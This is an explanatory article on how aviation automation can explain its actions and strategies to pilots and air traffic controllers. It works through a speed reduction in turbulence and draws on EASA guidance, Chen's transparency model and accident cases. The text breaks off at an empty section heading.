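# How automation can explain its strategy to pilots and air traffic controllers

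## What pilots and controllers need to hear from automation

Software flies most of a modern airline flight, and research groups are testing software that plans the instructions an air traffic controller would give. Pilots and controllers remain in charge while these systems run, so when a pilot sees the speed fall or a controller sees a proposed turn, they have to judge quickly whether the system is right. To do that, they need some idea of what it is doing, what it will do next and why. Engineers and psychologists have worked since at least the 1980s on what to tell them, how to word it and when to say it.

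Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, gave a keynote in June 2026 at the AIAA AVIATION Forum in San Diego. According to Aerospace America (2026), the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), she asked four things of any automated system that is to count as a member of a team. It should announce what it is doing and why, recognise when it is reaching its limits and ask for help, adapt as goals and conditions change, and explain its strategies in operational terms that a busy pilot or controller can grasp quickly. She gave the example of a pilot telling a colleague that the aircraft will slow to manoeuvring speed "if we hit any turbulence". Manoeuvring speed is, roughly, a speed low enough to protect the airframe in rough air. A system that merely learned to slow down in turbulence would not satisfy her, because the rest of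 the team would still have to guess what it was doing.

Pritchett based her case for this on the gap between authority and responsibility. Under Part 91.3 of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, the pilot in command is responsible for the outcome of the flight however much automation is in use, and this applies to remote pilots too. Pilots can hand authority to an automated system and take it back, but they remain responsible throughout. She objected that current designs let the automation act freely while a human, who will be blamed if it goes wrong, watches for the rare failure. People are poor monitors, and she cited a National Research Council report that had described them that way as early as 1951. She also rejected the idea that pilots are mainly a source of error for automation to remove. By her figures, something technical malfunctions on roughly 20% of normal commercial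 flights, and the crew usually deals with it without anyone hearing of it.

According to the journalist Paul Brinkmann's account of the same keynote, Pritchett also said that an explanation is good enough if it lets a busy pilot or controller monitor the automation easily and quickly. She thinks humans monitor poorly, but the two views are compatible if the automation does part of the monitoring. She borrowed from management the idea of a subordinate who can go away and do a job, and who knows when to call for help. Automation like this spares the pilot from watching constantly, and a usable explanation shortens the checks that remain.

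### The people and the machines

An airliner's two pilots divide the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or by setting the automation. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, works the radio, reads the checklists and speaks up when something starts to go wrong. They commonly swap roles between flights, but the captain remains in command in either role.

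Three systems do much of the flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, a height or a path. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, usually to hold a speed. The flight management system is the computer that stores the route, calculates speeds and heights along it, and sends these to the autopilot and autothrottle as targets. The autopilot and autothrottle each have several modes, which are settings that determine what quantity the device controls and how. A pilot who loses track of the mode can badly misjudge what the aircraft will do next.

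An air traffic controller manages the aircraft in a block of airspace called a sector, watching them on a radar screen. The controller issues clearances, which authorise or instruct an aircraft to take, for example, a new level, heading or speed. Any two aircraft must stay apart by at least the separation minimum, which en route is commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Much of the job is looking ahead, since two aircraft that are far apart now may be on course to meet in ten minutes. Pilots and controllers therefore need different things from automation, because a pilot thinks about one aircraft and what it can do, while a controller thinks about pairs of aircraft and how far apart they will be some minutes from now.

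### How crews keep each other informed

Throughout a flight, pilots keep doing what they do once in Pritchett's example. Before takeoff and again before the descent, the pilot flying gives a briefing that covers the planned route, the expected heights and speeds, and what the crew will do if, for example, an engine fails or they cannot see the runway. Between briefings, pilots make callouts, which are short standard phrases spoken at fixed points or when a value strays from its target. "One dot low", for instance, means that the aircraft is about 50 feet below the proper approach path. The other pilot should answer, to show that they heard the call and that someone is still flying the aircraft.

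A 1979 crash showed how much this matters. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) retold the case from the accident report in *The "Problem" of Automation*. As a commuter aircraft was landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, the first officer made nearly all the required callouts, and the captain answered none of them. The captain was incapacitated and may already have died of a heart attack. His silence did not seem strange because he was also president of the airline, had just hired the first officer, often flew low and hardly ever answered calls.

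United Airlines had earlier tested the same situation, in which one crew member goes quiet, by having captains feign a subtle incapacitation during a simulator approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice and correct the problem, and first officers were markedly reluctant to take over.

Norman relied on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who had studied teams of navigators, to explain what a crew gains by talking. Hutchins found that the navigators' continual talk kept everyone attentive, helped train new members and served as a natural check on errors. The simulator result also points to a benefit from talking, but Norman gives no comparison with teams that worked in silence, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

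### Norman's silent autopilot

In a paper published in 1990, Norman argued that automatic equipment performs well in normal conditions but gives the crew little or no indication of what it is doing. When conditions go beyond what the equipment can handle, the crew takes over without knowing how the situation developed. Norman disagreed with the common view at the time that accidents in highly automated industries came from too much automation.

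In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot kept the aircraft from swinging to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to work out the cause. The aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

The other case, which ended better, comes from a captain's confidential report of February 1987. The captain had levelled off at 35,000 feet in a three-engined jet when the second officer mentioned that he was feeding all three engines from tank 2, yet the reading for tank 3 was dropping. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, then noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. It was leaking fuel heavily and was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been compensating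 for the imbalance without any signal to the crew.

Norman then asks the reader to imagine one captain who hands control to the autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer to fly by hand. To the captain, the two arrangements are alike because someone or something else is flying. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". Even without a diagnosis, that remark would have prompted the crew to investigate, as the second officer's puzzled comment about the fuel gauge did. Norman concludes that the fault lies in missing feedback and interaction. He uses the Cape Cod crash as a control case because the same failure occurred there without automation.

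The autopilot turns the same control wheel that the pilots use, so in both cases the information was in plain view. Norman's strongest evidence is perhaps in a footnote about an informal re-run of the fuel leak, which he took part in, in a full-motion Boeing 727 simulator at NASA. The second officer had read the original report, and he too missed the position of the wheel. If that is typical, displaying the facts in the cockpit is not enough, and something also has to draw attention to the one that matters.

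However, the comparison makes the human look better than some real crews have been. Norman's first officer is experienced, sociable and at ease with the captain, while the Cape Cod first officer was not very free to speak, and the United crews were slow to act even when a colleague had stopped responding. The comparison also rests on two thought experiments, though Norman wrote that he planned to run them as a formal experiment. These doubts don't affect the narrower claim that a crew can't correct a problem nobody has brought to its notice.

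Norman thought the remedy was difficult. A competent programmer could write a routine to report unusual steering corrections or an unexpected drop in fuel level, but nobody knew how to write one for anomalies that designers had not foreseen. Designers also had little reason to try, because the device works well without informing anyone. The attempts he had seen tended to irritate as much as they informed, either reporting too little or interrupting too often. He particularly criticized alarms that go off whenever a single value crosses a threshold.

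A later accident supports his point about alarms. In November 2010 an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart during the climb out of Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a review for NASA, describe how the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts. The alerting system often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. The pilots could form a plan for landing only after they set the list of alerts aside and asked which systems still worked. They then landed successfully. The crew had plenty of messages but lacked an overall picture of the aircraft's condition, and the alerting logic could not take the wider situation into account.

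Mosier and colleagues describe an approach called coactive design, which makes Norman's idea of "interaction" more specific. Under this approach, partners in a joint task should be observable, predictable and directable, meaning that each can see the other's state and understanding of the task, anticipate what the other will do, and influence it. The pilot's sentence about turbulence meets all three requirements, because the colleague learns the plan, can expect the plane to slow when the bumps begin, and has time to object. The review also reports an experiment in a simple task environment, where people working with highly autonomous software agents felt they had a lighter workload than those working with less autonomous ones, but were less aware of what the system was doing. Norman's autopilot involves a similar tradeoff for its crew.

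### Announcement, intention, strategy and explanation

Pritchett described the turbulence sentence as explaining a strategy. Strictly, it states an action and a condition but leaves out the reason, which the other pilot supplies from training. This works well between two pilots but is riskier with an automated system, which may have chosen the same action in a quite different way. Four words that people often use loosely therefore need fixed meanings.

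An *intention* is the next action the automation has committed to, including an action that depends on a condition, such as slowing to manoeuvring speed if the aircraft meets turbulence. An *announcement* is a message about what the automation is doing or will do next, with or without a reason, such as "reducing speed to 250 knots". A *strategy* is a plan that links several actions to a goal and includes the conditions that would change the plan. For example, a strategy for rough air might be to slow down at the first bumps, request a lower level if they continue, return to cruising speed once the air is smooth, and reconsider the plan if the delay uses too much fuel. An *explanation* is a message that gives the reason for an action or a strategy.

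*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which is about a computer replica of British en route airspace where AI agents practise control, gives a good example of this last kind of message. The sample explanation says that the agent turned aircraft A to the right because A would otherwise have lost separation from aircraft B, and that it would have left A alone if B had been ten flight levels higher. A flight level is 100 feet, so ten make 1,000 feet, the usual vertical minimum. A controller can check that against the radar screen at a glance.

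The example is also operationally relevant, meaning it uses the quantities, events and goals controllers already work with, so they can judge the action or respond to it. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two software agents manage a simulated sector, with a display of the aircraft that each agent had treated as relevant to its decision. In one case, an agent was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. A controller objected that the catch-up speed was 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers concluded that the agent was too cautious without needing to know its algorithm.

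The wider term *transparency* means how far a user can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) define transparency more narrowly, as revealing a system's inner processes, and use *explainability* for making its outputs understandable. They point out that a system can have one without the other. A conflict detection tool might expose a neural network too complex for any controller to follow, while another might hide its workings but still give a usable reason, such as "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes".

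### Explanations for users and explanations for engineers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines AI explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with an appropriate level of detail and appropriate timing. Under this definition, even a correct explanation fails if it arrives too late to act on.

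The appropriate explanation depends on who needs it, so EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operational explainability serves the engineers who build a system, the authorities who approve it, and the maintenance staff and investigators who later examine what it did. They want detail about its inner workings, for instance to find bias in the data or the limits within which a model performs well. Such detail may mean nothing to a pilot on approach. Operational explainability serves the flight crew or controller using the system at work. According to EASA, these users want grounds for trust, help in anticipating the system, and an understanding of its actions and decisions.

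The agency's approval objectives for explainability build on this split. Accountability is a separate matter that depends on how much authority the system has, and EASA sorts AI applications into levels on that basis. At Level 1, the system assists and the human acts. At Level 2, the system may select and carry out actions under the user's full oversight, and the user remains accountable. This is Pritchett's division of authority and responsibility in regulatory language. Within Level 2, EASA separates cooperation, where the system follows a fixed division of tasks and helps the user reach the user's own goal, from collaboration, where the user and system share a goal and can revise strategies and tasks as they go. It regards communication as paramount only for collaboration. In its example of a shared descent, the system manages speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim, and each needs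 information about the other's next action to do this well.

Accountability is less settled at Level 3, where the system has full authority and a human either monitors remotely or is not involved. The 2024 paper left this question for later guidance. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue that extends to this level, and took comments until 12 August. Under American rules, a remote pilot already has the same accountability as a pilot on board, according to Pritchett's reading of Part 91.3.

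All these explanations are meant to produce calibrated reliance, in which pilots and controllers accept the automation's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warned that operators may over-trust or under-trust AI systems.

Mosier and colleagues saw the first danger in the Pilot's Associate, an early cockpit assistant that presented its assessment of a situation along with recommended responses. Pilots had no way to check the reasoning behind either, and Mosier and colleagues thought this could make them complacent. An explanation that only made the recommendation more convincing would increase that risk. The controllers who saw the 12-knot catch-up were better served because they had a reason they could test and reject.

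## What an explanation must contain, shown on a speed reduction in turbulence

The controllers who dismissed a 12-knot catch-up could do so because they knew how 12 knots changes the gap between two aircraft. Similarly, a pilot who knows what a lower speed does for an aircraft in rough air can test Pritchett's sentence about turbulence. Knowing this takes a little physics, which also shows how large the benefit is and when slowing down becomes dangerous.

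### Why a slower aircraft feels a weaker jolt

When an aircraft flies into a rising current of air, the air meets the wing at a steeper angle and lift increases suddenly. Engineers measure the jolt by the load factor, n, which is lift divided by weight. In smooth level flight n is 1, and at n = 1.5 everyone on board feels 50% heavier than normal.

The change of angle is roughly the gust's speed divided by the aircraft's speed, so a faster aircraft meets a smaller change. But lift also grows with the square of airspeed. Multiply the two effects and the extra lift turns out to be proportional to speed. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gave a simplified formula for this in its rules for small aeroplanes. Written for the load factor that the gust adds, it is:

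Δn = Kg · U · V · a / (498 · W/S)

- Δn is the added load factor, in multiples of the aircraft's weight.
- U is the vertical speed of the gust in feet per second.
- V is the equivalent airspeed in knots. This is the speed at sea level that would produce the same air pressure on the wing, and it is usually close to what the airspeed indicator shows.
- a is the lift-curve slope, or how fast the wing's lift coefficient rises with angle, per radian.
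- W/S is the wing loading, which is the weight in pounds divided by the wing area in square feet.
- Kg is the gust alleviation factor, a pure number below 1. It allows for the aircraft starting to rise with the gust before the full force builds up.
- 498 takes care of sea-level air density and the mixture of units.

The formula for Kg is 0.88μ / (5.3 + μ), where μ = 2(W/S) / (ρ·C·a·g) is a measure of the aircraft's mass relative to that of the air around its wing. The air density ρ is in slugs per cubic foot, C is the wing's average front-to-back width in feet, and g is 32.2 feet per second squared.

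An invented but plausible jet airliner at 15,000 feet, with a wing loading of 110 pounds per square foot, a lift-curve slope of 5 per radian and an average wing width of 13 feet, has a μ of about 70 and a Kg of about 0.82. An upward gust of 30 feet per second adds 0.67 g at 300 knots and 0.56 g at 250 knots, so slowing down by a sixth makes the jolt a sixth weaker. A downward gust of the same speed subtracts the same amounts, and the passengers briefly feel a third of their weight at 300 knots and a little under half at 250.

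The formula leaves out how a real airliner bends and responds over time. The FAA's *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014) describes how manufacturers can show that an airliner withstands both single gusts and continuous turbulence, which takes a much longer calculation. The formula is still good enough to show roughly how much difference a change in speed makes.

Slowing down in cruise may soften turbulence less than a passenger would expect. At high altitude, jet pilots fly by Mach number, which is speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At 35,000 feet in standard conditions, Mach 0.80 is about 461 knots of true airspeed (the speed through the surrounding air) but only about 257 knots of equivalent airspeed, because the air is thin. Slowing to Mach 0.76 lowers the equivalent airspeed to about 244 knots, which reduces the effect of the same gust by about 5%. A pilot who knows this might accept the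 slowdown but also ask for a smoother flight level.

### Why not slow down further

A wing stalls when the air meets it at too steep an angle, and lift then drops sharply. At the stall speed, V_S, the wing is at that limiting angle and can just carry the aircraft's weight. At a higher speed V it can produce up to (V/V_S)² times the weight before it stalls. If the invented airliner stalls at 160 knots with its flaps up, the 30-foot-per-second gust works out like this:

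| Equivalent airspeed (knots) | Load factor in the gust | Load factor at which the wing stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.67 | 3.52 |
| 250 | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 200 | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 190 | 1.43 | 1.41 |

The gust load falls in proportion to speed, but the wing's reserve falls with the square of speed. By 200 knots very little reserve is left, and at 190 the gust stalls the wing, even though 190 knots is well above the stall speed in smooth air. Stronger gusts stall the wing at higher speeds. For airliners, the Code of Federal Regulations sets a reference gust of 56 feet per second at sea level, falling to 44 at 15,000 feet. By the simplified formula, a gust of 44 feet per second stalls the invented airliner below about 208 knots. High altitude makes this worse, because the wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound.

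Manoeuvring speed, V_A, comes from the same square law. It is the speed at which the wing stalls just as it reaches the load factor that the structure must be able to carry:

V_A = V_S · √n

With n = 2.5, a usual limit for airliners, the example gives a V_A of 160 × 1.58, or about 253 knots. Below that speed, a pilot who pulls back hard will stall the wing before overloading it, but above it the same pull can exceed the structural limit. V_A falls as the aircraft burns fuel, because a lighter aircraft stalls at a lower speed. A 10% drop in weight lowers it from 253 to about 240 knots.

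V_A protects the structure against one full movement of one control by the pilot, but not against rapid reversals. For gusts, airliner manufacturers publish a separate rough-air speed, also called turbulence penetration speed, which is low enough to limit gust loads but high enough to leave a margin above the stall. It must also be far enough below the maximum operating speed that turbulence doesn't repeatedly set off the overspeed warning. Manufacturers usually give it as an indicated airspeed for lower altitudes and a Mach number for higher ones, and in cruise it can be close to the speed the aircraft is already flying.

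If the pilot in Pritchett's example was flying an airliner, "maneuvering speed" probably meant the rough-air speed, and a colleague would understand that. But some airline manuals also use "manoeuvring speed" for the minimum speed for normal turns at a given flap setting, which can be far slower and is unsuitable for heavy turbulence. EASA's objective EXP-11 calls for explanations in "a clear and unambiguous form", which an automated system could easily provide by giving the speed as a number.

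### Three versions of one message

Suppose the airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.80, its published rough-air speed is Mach 0.76, and an aircraft ahead has reported moderate turbulence. The automation could present its plan to the crew in at least three ways.

The first is a readout of control variables: "SPD TGT 0.80 > 0.76. AZ RMS 0.24, LIM 0.20. THR CMD −6%." An engineer would recognise a new speed target, a cut in thrust, and the reason for them, which is that root-mean-square vertical acceleration, a measure of shaking, has passed its limit. The readout is accurate, but pilots grade turbulence differently, as light, moderate or severe, based on how the aircraft moves and how hard people strain against their seat belts.

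The second is a bare announcement: "Reducing speed to Mach 0.76."

The third is an explanation: "Moderate turbulence reported 40 miles ahead. When it starts, speed will reduce to Mach 0.76 to lower gust loads, and return to Mach 0.80 after five smooth minutes. Tell ATC about the speed change." This gives the action, the trigger, the purpose, the end condition and what the listener has to do. It is several times longer than the announcement, which matters when the crew is short of time.

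A good way to compare them is to suppose that something is wrong and see whether the crew could tell.

If the automation has picked the wrong target speed and is about to slow to Mach 0.67, announcing that speed is enough. A pilot who knows the aircraft will reject it immediately, whatever the reason for it, and a longer message would only delay the objection.

Suppose a faulty sensor reports shaking in smooth air. The announcement gives an ordinary speed, so the crew has no reason to object and may suppose that the automation is saving fuel or delaying the arrival. The readout would in principle let them spot the fault, but only if they knew what the acceleration figure should be in calm air. If they had the explanation, they would only need to notice that the aircraft isn't shaking.

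Suppose the turbulence ends but the speed stays low. Only the explanation includes the point at which the crew should expect Mach 0.80 again, so without it the low speed would not look like an error.

Knowing the purpose also helps a crew override the automation correctly. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) distinguished operators who override faulty automation and adjust it correctly from those who override it and make a new mistake. A crew that believes the automation is slowing to delay its arrival might override it by slowing still further, towards the stall. A crew that knows it is slowing to reduce gust loads can look for a better way to do that, such as a different level. It can also change the trigger ("only if it's moderate") or the end condition ("stay slow until we've changed level").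 This is the "directable" part of coactive design, which Mosier and colleagues described, and it requires an explanation specific enough for the pilot to change parts of the plan.

All of this assumes that the stated reason is the one that produced the action. A false reason phrased in good operational language would be worse than announcing the action without a reason, because the crew would check the wrong thing.

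### The same slowdown seen by a controller

The controller is concerned about a second aircraft, 8 nautical miles behind on the same route at the same level and speed. Information about gust loads is of little use to a controller.

Mach 0.04 at 35,000 feet is about 23 knots of true airspeed, rounded here to 20 for simplicity. If the leading aircraft slows by 20 knots for 10 minutes and the one behind does not, the gap shrinks by 20 × 10/60, or 3.3 miles, from 8 miles to 4.7, which is below a 5-mile minimum. The speed reduction that made the cabin 5% smoother brings the gap down to that minimum after nine minutes, or after a little under eight with the full 23 knots.

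At 461 knots, the second aircraft reaches the rough air about a minute after the leader. If it also slows by 20 knots there, the gap stops shrinking at roughly 7.7 miles and no further action is needed. The word "turbulence" is therefore useful to the controller too, because it suggests that the next aircraft may slow as well. If the leader were slowing for a technical fault, the controller would have no reason to expect this and should expect the full loss of spacing.

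A message from the cockpit to the controller could therefore be: "Slowing to Mach 0.76 due to moderate turbulence, expect ten minutes." The crew knows the speed, cause and likely duration, but not usually the state of the traffic behind. A ground tool that has both could send a fuller message: "A slowing 20 knots for turbulence. B, 8 miles behind, is holding speed. Gap reaches 5 miles in 9 minutes. Slow B or change its level." Compared with the pilot's version, this message omits the purpose, gives the speed in knots instead of Mach, and is mostly about aircraft B. The listener's action also differs, because the controller is the one who can move aircraft B.

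The tool also does the controller's arithmetic. Chen and colleagues expected extra information in an interface to add to the operator's workload, but thought that calculating projections for the operator could offset some of the increase. "Gap reaches 5 miles in 9 minutes" is such a projection. A controller who receives only the two speeds and the present gap has less to read but must calculate when the gap will reach 5 miles.

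### When a pilot must report a speed change

The pilot's message ends with "Tell ATC", which is a duty under Annex 2 to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Byerly quotes the rules in *Un-Announced Speed Changes*, a presentation with data up to February 2019 from the FAA's Oakland centre, which controls air traffic over a large part of the Pacific. If a controller has assigned a speed, the crew must report any deviation immediately. Otherwise, the crew must report when the sustained cruising speed differs from the current flight plan by at least Mach 0.02 or 10 knots true airspeed.

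Under an earlier, looser limit, crews reported a change of 5% in true airspeed. The FAA calculated that this let an aircraft with a planned speed of Mach 0.81 or more change speed by Mach 0.08, about 48 knots, without telling the controller. That figure seems to cover the full range from 5% below the planned speed to 5% above it. A speed difference of 48 knots would use up the three spare miles in the example in less than four minutes.

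In the United States, the FAA's Aeronautical Information Manual still uses a percentage. Under it, pilots should report when their average true airspeed in cruise differs from the filed speed by 5% or 10 knots, whichever is greater. For an aircraft that filed 461 knots, 5% is 23 knots, so the crew need not report a 20-knot slowdown, even though it is twice ICAO's reporting threshold and could take the gap to the aircraft behind below the minimum. Mainland controllers have radar and can see an aircraft lose speed, which reduces the practical risk. However, *Reporting Speed Corrections of 10 Knots or 5% in Aviation*, Bolt Flight's commercial guide for pilots, warns that even a 5% change can undermine the software forecasts that en route controllers rely on.

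A missing report matters more over the ocean, where there is no radar to show the change in speed. A notice for Oakland's oceanic airspace required pilots to report each time their cruising Mach number varied, or was expected to vary, by 0.02 or more from their speed on entry or the speed they last reported. Because the requirement covers expected changes, a crew that fully expects turbulence and plans to slow down by that much arguably has to report the change before the turbulence begins.

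Byerly found that crews did not always report speed changes to controllers as required. The FAA sampled the first ten days of each month and found that weather had played a part in many of the unreported changes. Crews' text messages with controllers around those times included turbulence reports, hazardous-weather notices and requests to fly around weather. So a fair number of these crews were already in contact with the controller, and some had described the turbulence without saying that they were slowing down because of it. Byerly advised crews to add the speed change to whatever other request they were making.

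In another exchange from the same presentation, a crew handled a speed reduction properly. At 21:42 a cargo flight asked by text for Mach 0.80 "due to turb", and within a minute the controller told the crew to maintain that speed. An hour later the crew asked to return to Mach 0.84, and the controller approved it. The first request included the action and the cause but no end condition. At a typical cruising level, an aircraft behind it that stayed at Mach 0.84 would have gained about 23 miles in that hour.

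The controller's wording also determines how freely the crew can change speed. In Oakland's procedure, "maintain" assigns a speed because separation depends on it, while "speed change approved" leaves the crew free to vary it later. Once the controller had told this crew to maintain Mach 0.80, they no longer had an allowance of 0.02 and would have had to immediately report any further slowing for worse turbulence. Over the North Atlantic, controllers can release a crew from an assigned speed with the message "resume normal speed". According to OPSGROUP's *Resume normal speed on the NAT*, the crew may then vary their speed by Mach 0.01 without telling the controller, and must report a change of 0.02 or more but need no clearance for it.

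An automated system that plans to slow down in turbulence therefore has to keep track of whether ATC has assigned the aircraft a speed. For the same drop from Mach 0.80 to 0.76, its message might end with "Tell ATC" on one flight and "Ask ATC first: Mach 0.80 is assigned" on another. If it always ended with "Tell ATC", it would sometimes prompt the crew to abandon an assigned speed that was keeping two aircraft apart.

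### Chen's three levels

Chen and colleagues' examples include a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers and a planner for several unmanned vehicles. They did not write specifically for aviation, but pilots and controllers have the same basic difficulty of judging the actions of software they can't see inside. The resulting model, Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next.

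SAT sorts what an interface should show into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers its projection of what will happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty. A National Academies presentation phrases the levels as questions: what is going on and what is the agent trying to achieve (Level 1), why is it doing that (Level 2), and what should the operator expect to happen (Level 3)?

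In the turbulence message, "speed will reduce to Mach 0.76" belongs to Level 1. So does "to lower gust loads", because Chen and colleagues put goals in Level 1, although most people would call this one a reason. The turbulence report is Level 2 because it justifies slowing down. The return to Mach 0.80 is partly a further intention and partly a projection. For a controller, the clearest Level 3 information is that the gap will reach 5 miles in nine minutes.

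Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues thought an operator may not need all three of theirs. They suggested that when time is short, the proposed action and the projected outcome might inform a decision well enough without the reasoning. They offered this as an illustration and reported no test of it. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a later summary of simulation experiments with the squad robot and the vehicle planner, reports that operators performed better as the systems became more transparent. That supports showing more in general, but neither task was flying an aircraft or separating traffic.

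More transparency does not necessarily increase trust. Chen and colleagues expected an operator who learns that a system is unreliable to trust it less, and counted that as a success for the interface. In the faulty-sensor case, an explanation works if it leads the crew to cancel the slowdown.

### EASA's six contents

Under EASA's objective EXP-12, companies seeking approval of an AI system should define "relevant" explanations, meaning ones the recipient can use to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. The coffee test above is a small example of this. EASA lists six things an explanation might contain, but only as a first set of examples, so leaving one out does not by itself fail the objective.

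- The goal of the action, here to lower gust loads.
- A "historical perspective", meaning the assumptions and context behind the system's training. The turbulence system might have learned mainly from flights by heavily loaded aircraft, for instance.
- The usual way of reasoning, either as cause and effect or as steps with a weight for each factor.
- The contextual elements that the system selected and analysed, such as the turbulence report and the aircraft's present weight.
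- Strategic trade-offs between operational needs, cost and risk. Ten minutes at Mach 0.76 costs this flight about 30 seconds.
- The sources of the data. EASA's own example is two pilots who need to know which source the other used for the weather.

Set against the five parts of the turbulence message, the two lists compare as follows.

| Part of the message | Chen and colleagues | EASA, EXP-12 |
|---|---|---|
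| Action: slow to Mach 0.76 | Level 1 | Not listed, since the explanation accompanies an action |
| Trigger: moderate turbulence, reported ahead | Level 2 | Contextual elements, data sources |
| Purpose: lower gust loads | Level 1 | Goal |
| End condition: Mach 0.80 after five smooth minutes | Levels 1 and 3 | Not listed |
| Listener's task: tell ATC | Not listed | Not listed |

The largest difference is that Chen and colleagues give a whole level to predicted consequences and their uncertainty, while none of EASA's six items covers predictions. EASA addresses a system's confidence in its output, but under separate objectives. A designer who treated the six items as a complete checklist could produce a long, well-sourced explanation of why aircraft A is slowing without mentioning what will happen to the gap behind it.

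EASA's list better covers where a decision came from. Chen and colleagues have a general heading for reasoning, which could include data sources and trade-offs but doesn't require them. The data source can be decisive before anyone on board can feel the turbulence. A report from an aircraft that passed through ten minutes ago is better evidence than a forecast from before departure, and weather radar often shows nothing because turbulence in clear air gives it little to detect.

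Both lists describe the system and its decision but leave the user to work out what to do next. EXP-11 comes closest to including the listener's task, since EASA wants the explanation to help the user carry out the intended action. But for the controller in the example, "slow B or change its level" may be the most valuable part of the message. The Oakland data also suggest that a crew busy with weather can easily forget to report a speed change.

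### What a busy user can do without

The training history is the easiest part to leave out, because it is the same on every flight and pilots can learn it in the classroom. For the same reason, the explanation can also omit the system's usual reasoning, as long as the system is following it. Pilots already know why aircraft slow down in turbulence and don't need the gust formula during a flight. The weights on each factor would mean little to them at any time.

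The explanation can also omit the trade-off between time and comfort when the delay is only 30 seconds. The trade-off would be worth mentioning if the slowdown were likely to last for hours, or if it used enough fuel to affect the choice of airport.

An explanation to a pilot can often omit the purpose, because the trigger implies it. Pilots will understand "slowing for turbulence," but "slowing for weather" is ambiguous. The automation might be delaying the aircraft's arrival until a storm has cleared the airport, and the right correction depends on the purpose. The explanation can also omit the source once the crew can feel the turbulence.

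It is harder to decide whether to drop the trigger. Chen and colleagues' suggestion would drop it with the rest of Level 2 when time is short, leaving only the action and the outcome, but the faulty sensor is a reason to keep it. The trigger adds only one word, "turbulence". Without it, the crew can't notice that the automation is responding to turbulence in smooth air, and the controller has no reason to expect the next aircraft to slow down too.

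The explanation then needs only the action, the trigger, the end condition and anything the listener has to do. For the crew, it might read "Turbulence: slowing to Mach 0.76 until smooth. Tell ATC." If the crew has already told the controller, "Tell ATC" can also be cut.

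## How the reason is recovered from the algorithm

The message "Turbulence: slowing to Mach 0.76 until smooth" is accurate only if turbulence was what made the software lower its speed target. Some programs record the reason in the course of choosing an action. Others turn a list of numbers into an action with no intermediate step that a pilot would recognise, and engineers have to work out the reason afterwards.

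An explanation is *faithful* if the reason it gives is the one that produced the action. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a paper about language models, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The two are easy to confuse in a cockpit, because turbulence is a convincing reason to slow down even if the automation slowed down for a different reason.

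### Rules

A rule-based system compares its inputs with conditions that an expert wrote. For example, a rule might set the target speed to Mach 0.76 if root-mean-square vertical acceleration exceeds 0.20 g. When the reading reaches 0.24 g, the program lowers the speed. The reason for the change is the rule plus the reading that triggered it, and the program can log both.

Someone still has to translate "acceleration above limit" into "turbulence", which adds a claim that the program never checked. If the sensor is faulty, the message "Turbulence: slowing" can be wrong about the weather even though it accurately reflects the rule that the program applied. But because the message reflects that rule, a crew who notice smooth air are checking the condition that the decision was meant to depend on.

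Rules make it easier to explain why a program acted than why it didn't. Hawk, the rule-based agent in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, displayed the aircraft it considered relevant, which was enough for controllers to find its mistake of treating the 12-knot catch-up as a problem. But they were baffled when Hawk kept steering another aircraft that they thought could have gone back to its own navigation. A log of the rules that fired can't show why. The program would have to find the rule for returning an aircraft to its route and report which condition was still unmet.

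Hawk also plans no further than its next clearance, so it has no strategy to explain. Controllers can infer a plan from its list of past clearances, but that plan is their own interpretation.

An agent can also give its true reason for a bad action. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, point out that rule-based agents generally assume a standard manoeuvre will be safe in a familiar geometry. In complex traffic, that manoeuvre may solve one conflict and create a worse one a few minutes later. The explanation "Turning A because B is converging" would be faithful and easy to check on the radar screen, but it would not reveal the second conflict.

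### Planners and their decision records

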